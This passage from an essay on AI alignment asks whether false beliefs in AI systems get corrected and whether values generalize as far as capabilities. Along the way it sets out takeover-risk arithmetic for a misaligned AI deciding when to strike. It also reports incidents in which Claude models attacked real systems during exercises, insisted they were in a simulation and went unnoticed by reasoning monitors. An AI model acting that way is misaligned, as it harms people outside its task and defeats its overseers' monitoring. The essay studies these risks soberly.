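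These beliefs were less stable than those Slocum and colleagues implanted. In one test, when the user asked whether the model was sure and then said that authoritative references stated the opposite, the model backed down more often than models trained on a single false fact. Blatant errors, such as the claim that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, were among the hardest to maintain. So were claims about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, although these had been among the easiest to implant with the standard method. The model knew nothing about such events beforehand, so it tended to attribute the claims to its instructions.

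Sutradhar and Roger also measured how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" showed up in the model's internal activity while it answered. In the original model, these words appeared clearly when the claim in the instructions was false, but in the trained model they were no stronger for a false claim than for a true one. A further round of training rewarded the model for not mentioning the instructions, and they warn that this may have taught it to omit them without deepening its belief.

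It isn't clear whether more capable models would resist implanted false beliefs. Slocum and colleagues tested models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the larger ones held six implanted beliefs at least as firmly as the smaller ones. Among three sizes of GPT-4.1, the largest held them most firmly. Telling models how the implanting technique works made no difference. Sutradhar and Roger still think stronger models could be harder to fool, because they know more, have better insight into their own workings, and more easily notice when a claim conflicts with what they know. The models in both studies are far weaker than the best systems of late 2026.

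Whether a model corrects its own false beliefs may depend more on its training than on its size. Slocum and colleagues suspect that current methods of teaching models to reason give them no incentive to criticize what they already firmly believe. Developers could start to reward such criticism, since it would improve a model's judgment. But if it seldom helps with the tasks developers train on, a model could become much more capable without learning to do it.

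## Whether uncorrected beliefs weaken the argument about AI

Yudkowsky's argument has four premises: the world has one right description, wrong predictions are penalized, training corrects whatever produced them, and nothing comparable acts on goals. False beliefs that survive experience don't affect the first premise, since the factory opened in 1960 whatever the cook believes. They count against the second premise when no prediction ever fails, as with idle beliefs and beliefs about soufflés that nobody bakes. They count against the third when evidence arrives but the believer doesn't change, as with superstitions and flattering memories.

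Uncorrected false beliefs don't affect the fourth premise, because an agent that keeps some of them is no more likely to have the goals its developers intended. But the conclusion compares how well capabilities and alignment generalize. If accurate beliefs carry over to new situations less well than Yudkowsky supposes, abilities will too, and their lead over alignment shrinks. How much this matters is open to dispute. The remaining errors may be harmless to a powerful AI, or they may show that the argument separates beliefs from values in the wrong place. They may also change what kind of danger to expect. Some critics think alignment generalizes further than capabilities anyway.

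### Whether the surviving errors affect power

The simplest defense of the argument is that only errors that don't matter go uncorrected. Idle beliefs don't harm the people who hold them, and tapping an oven door or casting one mistaken vote does almost no harm. An AI that wanted to take control from people would need to be right about things like software and engineering, where mistakes show up quickly. False beliefs about the age of oven factories would not make it any less dangerous.

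This defense works best for subjects in which a machine can check its own work. Byrnes gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, with a built-in simulator that determined who had won. Proof assistants, programs that check every step of a formal proof, provide similar feedback in mathematics. He contrasts these with military strategy, macroeconomics, law and running a business, which have no such automatic check. An AI in a struggle with governments would need skill in several of these subjects. An imagined critic in his essay adds that armies abandon old strategies only after repeated catastrophes.

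Suppose a rule of strategy raises the chance of winning a contest from 50 to 60 percent. That is a large advantage, but an observer would need about 150 contests to have an 80 percent chance of telling it apart from luck at the usual 5 percent significance level. A programming agent can run 150 tests in an afternoon, while a country may fight only a few wars in a century, each with different weapons and allies, so its generals may never learn whether the rule works.

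Evidence also helps groups drop bad ideas. Byrnes notes that scientists who see the truth early can collect more and more direct evidence until their colleagues have to give in. Philosophers can't do this, so those with bad ideas may be promoted and hire others like them. A group of AI systems judging one another's strategies could have the same problem, especially if they shared their errors, as the three models in Kaddour and colleagues' software tests often did.

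But poor feedback doesn't favor people over machines. Generals and ministers learn from the same few wars and elections, so an AI could be badly wrong about strategy and still be less wrong than its opponents. A large enough lead in software or weapons could also make up for poor strategy. This leaves a narrower defense, that capabilities should carry over furthest in subjects where answers can be checked quickly, and less reliably when an agent has to predict how people will respond to something new. Any attempt to take power would involve such predictions.

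Forecasting tests could show how much uncorrected beliefs narrow the argument about AI. Researchers could ask successive models to predict one-off political and military events, and compare their progress with their progress in programming. If the two improve together, poor feedback isn't holding back the judgment that an AI would need to gain power, and the defense of the argument is right. If forecasts stall while programming improves, the exceptions to the argument include abilities that an AI would need to gain power.

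### Whether testing matters more than the difference between beliefs and values

Perhaps the important division is between what training tests and what it doesn't. Reality corrects a false belief only in situations where the belief leads to a failed prediction, and developers correct a bad value only in situations where they see it lead to bad behavior. Both kinds of correction leave gaps:

| | Often tested in training | Hardly ever tested |
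|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Whether a program will run | Whether the AI could defeat its makers |
| Values | Whether to insult a user | What to do if nobody could stop it |

On this view, both an AI's beliefs and its values should be reliable in the left column and unreliable in the right. An AI deciding whether to seize power would rely on a belief and a value that training never tested.

A similar idea came up in an online debate over the "historical value misspecification argument", the older claim that people would find it very hard to specify their values in a form a machine could use. Language models turned out to answer ethical questions well, and the participants disagreed about how far this undermined the claim. One critic of MIRI's position argued that if half of a model's training examples reward good conduct, training will correct bad conduct as strongly as factual errors, and that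 the corrections will become more detailed as the model improves. For example, a model that has learned never to lie will next lose points for refusing to lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding.

Defenders of MIRI's position replied that flaws in reasoning tend to affect many subjects, while flaws in values need not hurt performance in any. A flaw that stops a system from learning biochemistry will probably make it worse at economics too, so a test in either subject can expose it. But a system that cares less about human welfare needn't be any worse at astrophysics.

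They gave the example of developers who want an AI to maximize the amount of diamond in the universe, but whose AI wants to calculate digits of pi. If the AI believes that making diamonds is the best way to get what it wants, it will make them as diligently as an AI that wants diamonds, and testing its output won't distinguish the two. Getting a value half right doesn't help either. An AI that has come to like carbon in general has no reason to start preferring diamonds, whereas an AI that is good at half of science has a reason to learn the rest, because it is useful.

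Suppose, for illustration, that a reasoning flaw has a 30 percent chance of lowering a system's score in any given subject, and developers test 20 subjects. If the results are independent, the chance that every test misses the flaw is 0.7²⁰, or less than 1 in 1,000. If a bad value instead affects behavior in only one of 1,000 kinds of situation, and developers test 20 of those kinds at random, they have a 98 percent chance of missing it.

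Real defects don't always fit these assumptions. Some reasoning flaws are confined to one subject. Kahan and colleagues, for example, would have missed the political bias they found if they had used only the skin cream problem. Single false beliefs, such as the one that Slocum and colleagues implanted about a golfer, may spread even less.

Bad values may also spread more than the reply assumes. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, describe earlier experiments in which models trained to misbehave in one narrow way, such as writing insecure code, went on to deceive people and give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. They also compared OpenAI's models on a large set of alignment tests. Models that did better on one test tended to do slightly better on others, with an average rank correlation of 0.11, when chance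 would have given about zero. Good behavior on different tests is therefore linked, but too weakly for a good result on one test to predict the result on another well.

The reply is strongest for general methods of reasoning, because an agent relies on them in every new subject. Yudkowsky's argument also depends most on these methods. The reply is weaker for isolated beliefs and for biases limited to one subject, which can escape testing just as bad values can.

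A direct experiment would train one model to reason badly about a single subject and another to behave badly in a single setting, then give both a hundred tests on other matters. If the tests detected the two defects about equally often, the division between tested and untested would be the better one. If they usually detected the bad reasoning but missed the bad behavior, that would support the original argument.

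### An AI that is both dangerous and wrong

Capable people can keep false beliefs for years, as the store managers did, and some do great harm because of them. An AI could likewise be dangerously powerful and still be wrong about important things. Its mistakes might make people safer by causing its plans to fail, or put them at greater risk by leading it to try things that an agent with accurate beliefs would avoid.

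An AI that overrates its own power might act while people can still stop it. Suppose an AI with bad goals has a 5 percent chance of taking over today, and that chance will rise to 90 percent as people give it more responsibility. Its developers have an even chance of discovering its goals before then. If the AI judges its chances accurately, it will wait, and the overall risk of a takeover is 0.5 × 0.9 = 45 percent.

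An overconfident AI would strike today and succeed 5 percent of the time. If it fails, suppose people remove the danger four times out of five, and otherwise face the same 45 percent risk later. The overall risk is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.45 ≈ 0.14,

or less than a third of the risk from the accurate AI.

Overconfidence instead leaves people worse off if good defenses would have kept the AI's chance of takeover at 5 percent permanently. An accurate AI would then never strike, while an overconfident one would add a 5 percent risk of takeover and the damage from any failed attempts. Overconfidence helps people only if the AI's real chances would otherwise have grown and people notice the failure and act on it.

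Developers may not notice when their models act on a false belief. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The models were only trying to complete the exercise, not to take power. One of the incidents took place in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

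In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't. This claim could also have hidden the problem, since monitors that read a model's written reasoning missed the incident when Anthropic later tested them. The model's reasoning had led the monitors to treat the systems as simulated.

Anthropic at first thought that the models had attacked real targets because they believed them to be simulated. It now regards that as too strong a claim, and the different models give conflicting evidence about what accurate beliefs would have done:

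- An internal research model tested whether its internet connection was real and wrongly concluded that it was using a copy of the entire internet. When it realized the truth, it stopped. But this may have been luck, because in most of Anthropic's reruns the model continued.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, because it assumed that the exercise covered that company. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.
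- When Anthropic gave Mythos 5 clearer signs that the systems were real, it acknowledged more possible harm but behaved in much the same way. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognize a real system. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and it resembles motivated reasoning in people, since the conclusion that the systems were simulated allowed the model to continue. The reality-correction argument treats bad values and false beliefs separately, but here a reckless pursuit of the task seems to have protected a false belief from evidence that was in plain view. (Anthropic has only weak evidence about whether the model's internal state matched what it wrote.)

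Newer models did better but still not well. In one recreated exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Biased reasoning has also generally decreased across Anthropic's released models.

Investigators can learn more by rerunning such incidents and clearly telling the models the truth. If the models usually stop, their false beliefs were making them more dangerous. If they usually continue, their values are the larger problem. The more hopeful view, that mistakes make AI safer, would gain support if harmful plans failed early because of a miscalculation and developers then fixed the cause.

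### Whether alignment generalizes further than capabilities

Beren Millidge thinks the original comparison is probably backwards. In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), he argues that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about, so an AI's grasp of what people want should extend further than its power to act. Byrnes gives the example that he opposes making a super-plague even though he has no idea how to make one.

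Millidge was responding to a remark in a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, a reward model learns to predict which answers people will prefer, and the main model then trains to earn high scores from it. The paper suggested that the reward model usually generalizes better than the model it trains. Millidge gives five reasons to expect this:

1. Developers often make the reward model a small addition to a large network and put little effort into training it, but it still works well.
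2. Caution helps with judging. A system unsure whether an outcome is good can assume that it is bad and usually do fine, but a system unsure how to achieve something can't succeed just by being cautious.
3. Checking is often easier than creating, as with mathematical proofs.
4. People's problems seldom come from mistaking bad situations for good ones. More often, people don't know what they want or can't get it.
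5. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, well before they are any good at getting it.

He adds that language models have plenty of text about values to learn from, because people love to discuss them.

These are good reasons to expect a capable AI to understand human values, but weaker reasons to expect it to act on them. A child judges outcomes by her own wishes, while developers need an AI to judge them by other people's. The reward model is also separate from the model it trains, so the trained model may not behave well in new situations even if the reward model judges them well.

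Millidge himself warns that a powerful system trained against a weaker judge may find the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000, a system that searches through a million harmful plans will find about 100 that pass. He also leaves open which values to give an AI, and says he doesn't completely understand how to instill values in some kinds of agent.

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes the argument's evidence from human evolution. He attributes the leap in human abilities to culture. Other animals learn a great deal during their lives, but almost all of it is lost when they die. Humans pass on far more of what they learn, so their knowledge builds up over generations. Language models already take in human knowledge in bulk, so Pope sees no reason to expect a similar leap from them. He also expects that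 a model trained to act well in one situation will mostly act well in similar ones. Kulveit (2023), in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, replies that Pope's account is misleading about evolutionary history.

### How much an AI learns on its own

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model for AI training, but he thinks Pope's account of human progress leaves out people's ability not only to share ideas but to tell good ones from bad and keep building on the good ones. People can do this for centuries without anyone outside humanity teaching them anything new. The AI models available when Byrnes wrote largely depended on people to do it for them.

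To show how such learning affects values, he imagines a designer called Ev who created human brains 100,000 years ago. She wanted people to pass on their genes, so she gave them drives such as a taste for sweet food and an urge to explore. She tested them in Africa and left. When she returns today, she finds ice cream, birth control and people exploring video game worlds without leaving the house. Their drives are the same, but they have invented so many new options that those drives now lead to behavior she never expected.

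According to Byrnes, Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace don't think Ev should be disappointed, because humans haven't died out and most still want children. Byrnes replies that whether Ev is pleased depends on exactly what she wanted, which the story leaves open. Her surprise is what matters for AI, because developers could be surprised in the same way and might not like the result.

Ev was away the whole time, but developers can watch their systems more closely. If people take part in nearly every step of an AI's work, they can judge each new option as it appears. Millidge's argument then applies, since people can judge outcomes they couldn't have produced. If the AI learns on its own for a long time, its ideas and options change with nobody to judge them, and Soares's argument is stronger. Byrnes therefore attributes much of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people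 will supervise AI.

Suppose each discovery has a 1 percent chance of changing an AI's goals in a way its developers would reject. If the developers review every discovery, they have a chance to correct each change before the next discovery. After 100 discoveries without review, the chance of at least one such change is about 63 percent.

An AI that learns alone could also build up self-confirming beliefs, which could limit its abilities. Failed plans would reveal some of those errors, but not a change in its goals.

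Byrnes leans toward pessimism because he doesn't expect close supervision to last. To run a company, for example, an AI has to keep working out new things in areas that nobody predicted. He also sees a limit to what obedience can achieve. Governments fund research on dangerous viruses, and he thinks the risk of a catastrophic leak far outweighs the benefits. An AI that only followed people's preferences wouldn't stop this research. To try to talk people out of it, an AI would need good judgment from some other source, and Millidge doesn't identify one in his argument.

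Experiments in 2026 gave mixed results on how far trained values carry over to new situations. Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5 percent of a model's reinforcement training with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution, and the resulting model beat a comparison model on 44 of 53 independent tests. Training on health conversations alone also improved behavior on other subjects. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that training on stories about well-behaved AI systems made little difference in realistic tests. *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, found that practice on cases resembling a test improved behavior on that test but not on separate audits, while training a model to give thoughtful ethical advice improved behavior on both.

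In all these experiments, people planned the models' training and then tested their behavior, so the results provide little evidence about an AI that learns alone. A better test would be to let a system learn for months without supervision and then audit its behavior in situations it didn't expect. If its abilities grew, continued good conduct would favor Millidge and Pope's case, while worsening conduct would favor Yudkowsky and Soares's.
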